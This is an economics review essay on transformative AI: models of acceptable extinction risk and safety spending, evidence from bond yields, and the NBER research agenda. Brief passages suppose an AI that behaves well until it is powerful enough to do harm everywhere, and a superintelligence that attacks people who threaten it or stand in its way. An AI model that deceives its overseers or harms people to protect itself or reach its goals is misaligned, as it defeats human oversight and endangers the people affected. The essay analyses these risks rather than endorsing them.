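The argument fits AI less well than nuclear weapons. It is strongest when the danger comes from possessing a technology, because faster progress then shortens the dangerous period. If the danger comes from developing something new, such as an AI system whose behaviour nobody can predict, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress can raise or lower the total risk, and that stopping progress entirely is safest. In their December 2025 version, however, they conclude that if any risky technology already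 exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. These results concern progress across all technologies together, so they do not support building powerful AI before the means to control it.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Charles Jones applied this kind of reasoning directly to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which the *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. He imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year that it runs, but with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run it and then keeps the level of consumption it has reached. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

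yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth in consumption

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. The size of the population and the weight people put on the future both drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly 6 times average consumption of about $40,000. Running the AI for its first year therefore costs 6% of consumption (1% × 6) and brings a gain of 10%. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose, and they should switch the AI off when the multiple reaches 10.

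How soon that happens depends on γ. With logarithmic utility, the multiple is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption (taking today's consumption as 1), so it reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, the multiple is 7 × consumption − 1, which reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If γ is 3, people should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

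If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% chance of extinction each year, the first year's loss of 12% exceeds its gain of 10%. Society should then never switch it on, for any of these values of γ.

Jones also works out a version in which society decides only once. It can adopt AI and face an immediate, one-time risk of extinction, or never adopt it and keep growing at 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

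| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and longer lives | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption is worth a risk of only 7.1% because, when γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much good consumption can do. On a scale where being dead is worth 0 and a year of average American life today is worth 6, a γ of 2 means that no amount of consumption can raise a year above 7. Ordinary growth would already bring the average future year to 6.5, after discounting. Infinite consumption therefore adds at most half a point, which is 7.1% of 7. Jones also avoids the infinite answers of Weitzman's dismal theorem because he counts death as zero instead of infinitely bad.

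Longer lives change the result because they are not subject to this limit. In the columns with longer lives, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. A second century of life is worth about as much as the first, however rich people are. By the same formula, halving the death rate without any faster growth would justify a risk of about 26% when γ is 2. Most of the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on medical gains, whose size Jones assumes rather than estimates.

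Most estimates of γ from studies of how people work and invest are above 1, but they vary. At Trammell and Aschenbrenner's value of 1.5, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 10% for faster growth alone, twice that at a γ of 2. The estimates also come from people whose incomes change by modest amounts, so they are weak evidence about the value of becoming 55 times richer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that very little extinction risk is acceptable once γ is above 1.

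### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much making it safer is worth. He starts from the value of a statistical life, the kind of measure that Weitzman had extended to civilisation. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use values of about that size when they write safety rules.

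If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time, at roughly 5 to 10% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back on economic activity, giving up nearly 4% of GDP, though Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

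These calculations assume that the money would remove the whole risk, so Jones builds a model in which it may not. In his main case, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

Changing one input at a time gives optimal spending of between 5.9% and 29.5% of GDP, with the lowest figure when spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Halving either the risk or the value of a life gives 8.3%. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

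The percentages in the March 2025 version appear to contain a units error. In the main case, ten years of spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The two figures differ because the model measures income over ten years but sets the value of a life at 180 times one year's consumption. The multiple should be 18 if consumption is also measured over ten years.

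With consistent units, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero until the risk reaches about 2.4%. A 5% risk still justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. The published chapter's abstract retains the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases considered. After the correction, that conclusion holds only with a risk of several percent or some concern for people not yet born.

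### Adopting a risky technology gradually

Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on productivity was among the smallest, has also studied how fast a transformative technology should spread. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity in many industries but might turn out to be dangerous, for example because people misuse it. In the model, society learns about the danger over time.

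An example shows why adopting a technology gradually can be better. Suppose a technology brings a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 300 if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 20%. Adopting it everywhere at once is worth 20 on average (80 − 60). Now suppose a tenth of the economy tries it first, which reveals whether it is harmful, and the delay reduces the other industries' gain by 5%. If the technology is safe, the total gain is 95.5. If it is harmful, the loss is 30. The average is about 70, compared with 20 for adopting it everywhere at once.

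The advantage of going slowly depends on the harm being hard to undo. If everyone could quickly drop a technology that proved harmful and lose only 15 in total, adopting it at once would be worth 77, slightly more than the 76 from going slowly. But firms may have dismissed their old staff and scrapped their old systems by the time the harm becomes clear.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is usually best to adopt a new technology slowly at first and then faster as evidence of its safety accumulates. The model also implies that faster improvement in the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity.

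Unregulated firms adopt AI too fast because other people bear part of the damage. A uniform rule across industries helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes tentative support for a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors.

This case for caution holds even if the potential harm falls short of extinction and the risk can't be estimated precisely. But it holds only if early use reveals the danger while the damage is still small. A trial in a tenth of the economy would not protect against an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do harm everywhere.

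### Guessed probabilities, future people and rival companies

The most obvious objection is that the risk estimates are guesses from outside economics. Jones calls his figures of 1% and 2% a year "completely made up". He responds by calculating the highest acceptable risk, so that readers can compare it with their own estimate. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If γ is 2, both figures exceed the 4.9% risk that faster growth can justify but are far below the 29% that longer lives can justify. Readers who accept the survey must therefore still judge whether AI will extend lives, which economics can't predict any better than medicine can.

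Another objection is that the models neglect future generations. Jones gives them no weight in the main case of his spending model, partly to show that even selfish people should care about extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about survival likewise holds for impatient people.

Giving the future more weight does not always favour caution. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, when γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but not longer lives, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

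The 91% figure depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If researchers could make AI safer by waiting, later generations would still get the longer lives at a much lower risk. Jones accepts that delay may be best. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online summary and extension of his paper, finds in its corrected results that a pause is sometimes the best choice.

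Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people would consider extinction worse, so they would accept less risk than his table allows.

In these models, the value of a future also depends almost entirely on consumption and survival. Aschenbrenner notes that his model does not cover a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Ruan argues that such measures leave out much of what makes a life good, including health, relationships and control over one's own choices.

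The most important objection for AI is that Jones's models assume a single planner makes the decisions, whereas in reality several companies and governments compete. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, an online essay that extends his work, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one participant pointed out that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons no matter how rich they become. Greater wealth would then not make them safer, because each country would still fear falling behind.

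Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology reduces total risk only if governments fail badly and for a long time. Competition between military powers could easily be such a failure. Jones thinks AI companies impose enormous risks on other people, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

Even a government willing to tax AI developers would find the right tax hard to set. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxing developers for the harm they may cause is not enough when developers disagree about the risk and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. They suggest that the regulator first decide whether a system needs a closed trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw it.

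People would also disagree about how much risk to accept. By Jones's reasoning, poor people should be willing to take larger risks than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. But people can't choose their own level of extinction risk, so a country or company that takes the risk exposes everyone.

### Actual spending on safety

One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly three quarters of what the five largest US technology firms spent on capital in 2025. Spending on safety is far smaller. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds. They think this greatly understates total effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and any work that also prevents smaller disasters.

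*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares spending on AI safety with Jones's recommendations and finds that it is less than a thousandth of the recommended amount ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). If the target is 1% of US GDP, safety work would be receiving less than $290 million a year.

A reader of the post objected that the comparison does not measure how much risk each dollar removes. Many people in the field believe that some of their colleagues' projects make AI more dangerous, and the reader feared that spending $100 billion a year would do more harm than good.

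More spending could be worthwhile even if Jones's percentages are wrong. If we count only the roughly 340 million people now living in the United States and value each life at $10 million, an extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. Jones's main case implies that the first billion would lower it by only about one in eight million, so the corrected optimal spending in that case is zero. But his formula assumes that the first billion reduces risk hardly more than the hundredth. The field spends so little that its best projects may still lack money, so the first billion could reduce risk far more than his formula implies.

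## What financial markets say about transformative AI, 2023 to 2026

Jones had to assume his probabilities of extinction, and forecasts of explosive growth depend on guesses about when capable AI will arrive. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed looking for evidence of both in bond prices. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information.) People would have little reason to save today if they expected to be far richer, or dead, in ten years. Borrowers would then have to offer higher long-term interest rates to attract lenders. Those rates were low when the paper was written in January 2023.

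### How expectations affect interest rates

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. In the standard model,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth in consumption per person + yearly chance of extinction

Impatience is the return people want for waiting, which Chow and colleagues set at 1% a year. γ, as in Jones's models, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Suppose γ is 1 and people will consume 10% more next year. An extra dollar next year will be worth about 10% less to them than a dollar now, so they will lend only if they get about 10% more back. If there is also a 3% chance that nobody will be alive to collect, they will want about 3 percentage points more.

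| Expected growth | Yearly extinction risk | Real rate if γ is 1 | Real rate if γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 0 | 11% | 21% |
| 2% | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| 10% | 3% | 14% | 24% |

Expecting either abundance or extinction would lead investors to demand a high real interest rate, so a high rate would not show which they expected, but a low rate is evidence that they expect neither. At the end of 2022, investors were lending to the US government for 30 years at 1.6% above inflation through Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

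Investors cannot be certain about AI, so Chow and colleagues also built a version of their model with probabilities. The economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. Growth then jumps to 30% or, with a 15% chance, humanity dies out. If transformative AI has no chance of arriving, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%, well above the actual 1.6%, so the changes in rates it predicts are more informative than the levels.

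| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (close to Cotra's updated forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors put very little weight on transformative AI within ten years. The table supports this conclusion, because a rise of 6.5 points would be impossible to miss. But a 10% chance of transformative AI would add only half a point, which could easily have been hidden in the two-point rise in the 30-year real rate during 2022. Chow and colleagues attribute that rise mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and the Federal Reserve.

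### Do real rates follow growth?

The link between growth and real rates comes from theory, and earlier studies had found it to be weak or absent. Chow and colleagues thought those studies measured expected inflation badly. In a longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. When expected growth over the next ten years rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point.

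If that slope held far outside the range of the data, growth of 10% instead of 2% would raise real rates by about four percentage points. This is half the rise that the relation predicts when γ is 1, but it would still be easy to see. However, changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

They also found that faster growth had tended to follow higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Their fitted line implied growth over the following decade of 2.6% a year in the United States, where the ten-year rate was 1.6%, and 0.7% a year in Britain, where it was −0.2%. They warned that this took the line "far too seriously", but both figures are far below explosive growth.

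The evidence on how people respond to extinction risk is much more indirect. After a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people had personal medical information that they had good reason to believe, so their behavior is weak evidence of how savers respond to a disputed risk that everyone shares.

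### Real yields in 2026

Real rates have risen considerably since Chow and colleagues wrote. The ten-year TIPS yield began 2026 at 1.94%, according to Convextrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). It reached 2.438% at a July auction, the highest auction yield for that term since October 2008, according to *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* by the investment writer Enna (2026). By November 16 the yield was 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). The line that gave 2.6% growth in 2022 would now give about 4%.

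Convextrade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026) reports a 30-year real yield of 2.73% in mid-May. That is 1.1 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022, the same rise that the model associates with a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. If AI were the only cause, investors would have gone from dismissing transformative AI to taking it quite seriously.

AI is clearly not the only cause. A Reuters columnist attributes part of the rise in 2026 to an oil shock and the inflation that followed, though he thinks AI may matter more. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend $7.6 trillion on AI over five years. That much borrowing and building can push up interest rates even if the data centres turn out to be a poor investment, which is a different mechanism from the one Chow and colleagues described. An ordinary productivity boom can also raise real rates without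 explosive growth. Klein points out in the newsletter The Overshoot that real rates rose during the boom of the 1990s, from a higher starting point than today's.

### Bond yields around AI releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) try to separate AI from everything else that moves markets by looking at the days around new model releases. Their first version covered 15 release dates. The July 2026 version covers 30, from the launch of ChatGPT to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and includes the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

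Long-term yields fell. Ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS both moved in this direction, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some Treasury maturities, and yields were still lower six weeks later. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so investors were paying more for safe bonds. (A summary by MIT Sloan has this the wrong way round.)

To test whether chance could explain the falls, Andrews and Farboodi randomly shuffled the release dates within each year 5,000 times. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, about 4% of the shuffles produced movements as large as the real ones, after an adjustment for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, 13% did, so the result is much less secure over the longer window.

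They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The forecasters' median date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases, which account for most of the fall in yields. It moved further away around the other 13, when yields showed no clear change. Leaving out any single release date has little effect on the results, even that of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

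By the interest-rate relation, good news about AI should have raised yields, but they fell. Taken literally, the falls mean that each release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year (if γ is 2) or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or a world without scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the total is 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid progress in AI removed most of the growth investors had expected.

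A lower risk of extinction cannot be the whole explanation, because the price of ordinary Treasury bonds relative to TIPS also moved. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss three other readings:

- AI's gains may go to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income and save more as a result.
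- Wealthy people save a larger part of what they gain, and some of that money goes into safe assets.
- Faster growth would bring in more tax, which would make US government debt safer. The price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around most releases, which counts against this.

In the first two readings, yields fall even though investors expect AI to speed up growth. The economist Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This fits the first reading, since investors might expect the gains from open models to spread more widely. However, the number of releases is small.

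In an October 2025 newspaper article, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) took the bond market's reaction as a sign that investors doubted AI would bring sustained or widespread growth. They seem right to be more cautious in their 2026 paper, where they conclude that the data cannot settle which interpretation is right.

In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate of interest, which is the real short-term rate once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but in the days around AI releases, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government borrowing explained only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

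They took their approach to AI releases from Andrews and Farboodi and from Björkegren, so their results are only partly independent confirmation. Their data stop at the end of 2025, before the latest jump in yields. If investors change their minds about AI gradually, for instance by using it at work, a study of launch dates will miss most of the effect.

### Insurance against an AI transition

Investors may buy AI shares to insure themselves against harm from AI. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models an event in which AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so their consumption falls by a quarter. The best insurance would be a stake in every company that gained from the change, but founders and early investors hold much of that equity, and some of the companies do not exist yet. Shares in listed AI companies are a partial substitute.

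In Chen's main example, the event multiplies the dividends of listed AI companies by 3.2 and those of other companies by 1.2. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption. AI shares therefore pay out most when households most need the money. If the event has a 1% chance each year, investors will pay 26.5 times annual dividends for AI shares and 13.3 times for others. With a 0.1% chance, the multiples are almost equal, at 10.4 and 9.8.

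Extinction risk reduces the premium because insurance has no value to investors who do not survive. If a fifth of these events end in extinction, the multiple for AI shares drops from 26.5 to 20.5.

The same reasoning applies to safe bonds. If a dollar is worth 3.2 times as much in an event with a 1% chance, it is worth about 2.2% more on average (1% × 2.2), which lowers the safe interest rate by roughly two percentage points. The event also adds half a point a year to expected growth in total consumption. Real rates can therefore be low even when investors expect AI to speed up growth, if they fear that they themselves will lose out.

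Government policy could change these prices. Suppose output grew tenfold while households' share fell to a twentieth of its old level, halving their consumption. A 30% tax on AI's owners could raise household consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the revenue. Investors who expected such a tax would need less insurance and pay less for AI shares.

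Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents wrote most of the paper. The preface warns that one result, about households blocking AI development, holds only if there is no extinction risk, though this does not affect the share-price results. The paper shows that fear could produce a large premium, but it does not show that fear has done so. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the model but could also reflect faster profit growth.

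### How much can prices reveal?

Low interest rates are weaker evidence against extinction than against fast growth, because it is hard to benefit from correctly predicting extinction. The obvious bet is to short long-term bonds, which pays if rates rise. Chow and colleagues calculated that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of a fund of long-dated TIPS by about 60%, and that at least $1 trillion was at stake in Treasury bonds alone. But the winnings are useful only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money. People who expect extinction could instead borrow and spend now, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow.

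The bet can also pay off when the bettor is wrong about AI, because real rates can rise for other reasons. The 30-year real rate rose by 1.1 percentage points between the end of 2022 and May 2026, so someone who had sold such a fund short over that period would have gained roughly a fifth, before paying the interest and inflation adjustments due on the bonds.

Chow and colleagues expected concentrated wealth to weaken the link between growth and interest rates but not eliminate it. They argued that richer investors have more influence on prices, and that growth of 30% a year could hardly leave everyone else behind. Later models show that even the direction of AI's effect on rates is uncertain. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to be wealthy when AI arrives, because wealth determines how much of the automated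 labour each will control. They demand higher interest to lend, and one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. A year later, Maresca published a model in which AI lowers interest rates because its gains go to people who do not buy safe bonds.

Whether growth raises interest rates also depends on the kind of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". An extra dollar would soon be worth little to people if AI mostly let them buy more of what they already have, but they might want to save for new goods, such as treatments that added decades of healthy life. Chow and colleagues accept that real rates might not rise if AI brought such goods, although rates would still rise if investors feared extinction.

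Share prices, which many people look to instead, are harder to interpret. A simple rule values a share at next year's dividend divided by the interest rate minus the growth rate. If γ is 2 and impatience is 1%, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 5% and values shares at 33 times dividends. Growth of 10% gives an interest rate of 21% and values them at only 9 times. Very fast growth could therefore make the average share cheaper relative to its dividends. The companies that developed transformative AI might also be unlisted, or governments might tax or nationalise them. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's share price around model releases.

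Investment by technology companies suggests more optimism about growth than bond prices do. Wachter and Wachter infer from this investment and from industry forecasts that expected GDP growth is high but very uncertain. But the managers of a few companies make these spending decisions, and a company can do extremely well without changing the economy's growth rate much. For example, a $1 trillion rise in AI companies' annual profits over ten years would equal about 3.4% of US GDP, or a third of a percentage point of growth a year, and part of it would come at the expense of other businesses.

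Investors' growth expectations are just as hard to infer from the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq fell by 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. These are mostly worries about particular companies' profits. If investors had also given up on very fast growth, real yields should have fallen, but the ten-year yield rose from 2.63% on November 6 to 2.92% on November 16.

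## Research agendas for the economics of transformative AI, 2023 to 2026

Economists cannot infer from bond and share prices how likely transformative AI is. From 2023, a small group argued that the profession should study its consequences anyway. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia had switched from studying financial crises to AI in 2015, according to Cole (2026) in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. He began with a set of scenarios.

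### Korinek's scenarios

In December 2023 Korinek described three possible futures in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. AI might keep automating tasks gradually, as computers had for decades, AGI might arrive within 20 years, or it might arrive within five. In March 2024 he and Donghyun Suh put these scenarios into a growth model in which work consists of tasks of varying complexity and machines can perform increasingly complex ones. New equipment raises wages by making each worker more productive, while automation can lower them by crowding workers into the tasks that remain.

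In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) reports that with gradual automation, investment keeps up and wages rise. If AGI arrives, output grows more than tenfold in 20 years, but wages collapse once machines can do everything. If some tasks always stayed too complex for machines, wages could rise forever. Korinek wanted governments to look for policies that would work reasonably well in every scenario rather than bet on one.

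He also compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. Before industrialisation, land was the scarce input, and labour was not especially valuable. Industry made labour scarce, and living standards in advanced economies have since grown about twentyfold. Machines that could do people's work would end that scarcity and make land, raw materials and perhaps energy relatively more valuable.

### The nine challenges

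Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson and the University of Toronto's Ajay Agrawal turned these concerns into a research agenda. They circulated a white paper in November 2024, after a workshop at Asilomar, California, that March. They released a revised version through the NBER in 2025 and published it in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, in November 2026.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's white paper, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, argues that economists cannot wait until the technology exists to study it. Forecasters on Metaculus had moved their median date for a general AI system from 2062 to 2032 in about four years. The economic effects might build slowly and then arrive suddenly, and by then it would be too late for governments to start working out a response.

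Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe transformative AI as a "non-zero probability scenario" in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, and argue that it deserves study because its effects could be so large. "Non-zero" is too weak a standard, because it would also justify studying Nordhaus's hypothetical asteroid, which has a one in 10^1,000,000 chance of hitting. The argument works if the probability is substantial and the research is much more useful before transformative AI arrives than after. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI replaces most workers within ten years, and that designing a new tax system takes five. Starting now would probably prove unnecessary, but a government that waited for mass layoffs could lose much of its revenue before the new system was ready.

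Brynjolfsson and colleagues named nine "Grand Challenges" in the 2025 version. The questions below come from the white paper, in simpler words.

| Challenge | One of its questions |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | Will energy, computing power or raw materials become the main bottleneck? |
| Innovation | How much of science can AI automate, including the testing of hypotheses? |
| Income distribution | Can social insurance still work if most people no longer live from wages? |
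| Decision-making power | Will AI favour large organisations or spread expertise to small ones? |
| Geoeconomics | How can countries with little technology of their own avoid being left behind? |
| Information flows | What happens to knowledge when real and synthetic data are hard to tell apart? |
| Safety risks | When should society slow or stop the development of AI? |
| Human well-being | How can people find meaning if Keynes's "economic problem" is solved? |
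| Transition dynamics | How can institutions adapt if change is sudden, or reverses direction on the way? |

The white paper's questions about safety are how to measure existential risk, how to weigh it against faster growth and longer lives, and what would give companies a reason to make AI safe. It focuses particularly on races, in which a researcher may gain a promotion by moving fast, a company may gain customers and a country may gain power, while everyone shares the danger. Economists call such harm to other people an externality, and they have long experience with taxes and rules that make polluters take it into account. An AI race between countries is a harder case than pollution within one country, because no world government can tax every country that joins.

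### Sixteen studies that assume the technology exists

Brynjolfsson opened an NBER conference at Stanford in September 2025 by asking the authors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that AI had become what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". In this scenario, millions of systems match or surpass the brightest people in nearly every intellectual field, and each works 10 to 100 times faster. Each author had to work out what would follow in their own area. The NBER published the sixteen studies on September 4, 2026, as *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

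The NBER's 2019 volume mostly dealt with systems that were good at specific tasks. Only a few of its authors considered full automation, whereas the 2026 authors had to start there. A new group of enthusiasts cannot explain the whole change, because Korinek, Joseph Stiglitz, Charles Jones and Benjamin Jones wrote for both volumes, and AI systems had improved enormously in between.

Pascual Restrepo's chapter "We Won't Be Missed" is about what happens to work and wages when computers can do every job that matters economically. In earlier work with Acemoglu, Restrepo argued that people have an advantage in new tasks, but in this chapter machines can do those too. He distinguishes essential work, without which growth would stall, from accessory work, which the economy could grow without. Producing energy is essential, whereas much of hospitality might be accessory.

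As computing power expands, firms automate all the essential work, because leaving any of it to people would hold back growth. People may keep some accessory work, but as in Hanson's model, machines cap their pay, and wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same job.

A simple version of the result is

output = computing power + human work

where human work is measured by the computing power that could replace it. If each is worth one unit, output is 2 and workers receive half. If computing power grows to 99 units, output is 100 and workers receive 1%. Their pay has not fallen, but the economy is 50 times larger and they have gained nothing from it as workers.

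Restrepo's conclusion depends on two strong assumptions: that machines can do all essential work, and that computing power can keep expanding. If one essential task always needed a person, it would become a bottleneck and the wage for that task would rise. The chapter describes where the economy ends up but gives little help in judging whether getting there would take ten years or a hundred.

If wages become a tiny share of income, wage taxes can no longer fund government. In another chapter, Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that governments could first shift from taxing labour to taxing consumption, and later tax autonomous AI systems directly.

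Benjamin Jones, who as a reviewer for Open Philanthropy had thought 30% growth very unlikely, studies the use of AI in research. He finds AI that helps a little with many tasks can matter more than AI that excels at a few, because physical experiments, regulators and users would slow progress even if intelligence were unlimited. Suppose a drug takes three years to design and seven to test and approve. Instant design would shorten the total to seven years, while AI that halved the time for every step would shorten it to five.

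### Extinction and asteroids

Charles Jones's chapter deals most directly with catastrophic risk, examining how much to spend to reduce it. According to DT Next, Jones admits that the question "at first struck me as too open-ended" for standard economics. The editors' introduction repeats his main estimate of around 16% of GDP a year, but that figure depends on an apparent error in units.

Judith Chevalier, who discussed the chapter at the conference, agreed that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubted that what people pay for their own safety shows what they would pay to prevent extinction. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) compares AI with asteroids. By her rough calculation, the United States has spent at most $3 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids, which halved Americans' yearly risk of dying from one, previously 2.4 in a million. Over ten years,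 that prevents about 4,100 expected deaths at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. The cost per death prevented may be even lower, because she counts only ten years of a reduction she treats as permanent.

Americans seem to care about asteroid defense, since only 9% in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on it. Chevalier suggests that the public finds small probabilities hard to judge, which would be a bigger problem for AI because its risks cannot be calculated from orbits, as an asteroid's can. Countries can also free-ride on each other's spending. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defense, and other countries spend almost nothing. With AI, the problem might be worse than free-riding, because other countries could take more risks to get ahead if the United States restrained its own developers.

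Chevalier's evidence about what governments do makes Jones's recommended budget look politically unlikely, though it cannot refute his argument that they should adopt it. She concludes that researchers should prioritize finding institutions that could raise such sums.

Another participant, Joshua Gans, reported in *I think we will be ok* that quite a few people at the conference, mostly from Silicon Valley, thought superintelligent AI might well kill everyone. He replied that such a machine would attack people only if they threatened it, and that people would not threaten something so valuable. His reply overlooks the possibility that a machine might harm people who stood in the way of some other goal, and people do switch off valuable machines they have stopped trusting. Gans took the risk seriously but thought malicious people using AI deserved more attention.

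### Proposals outside the NBER

The NBER does not let its authors recommend policies, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2* had no such restriction. It appeared in December 2025 with 21 essays, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), and Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek were among its five editors.

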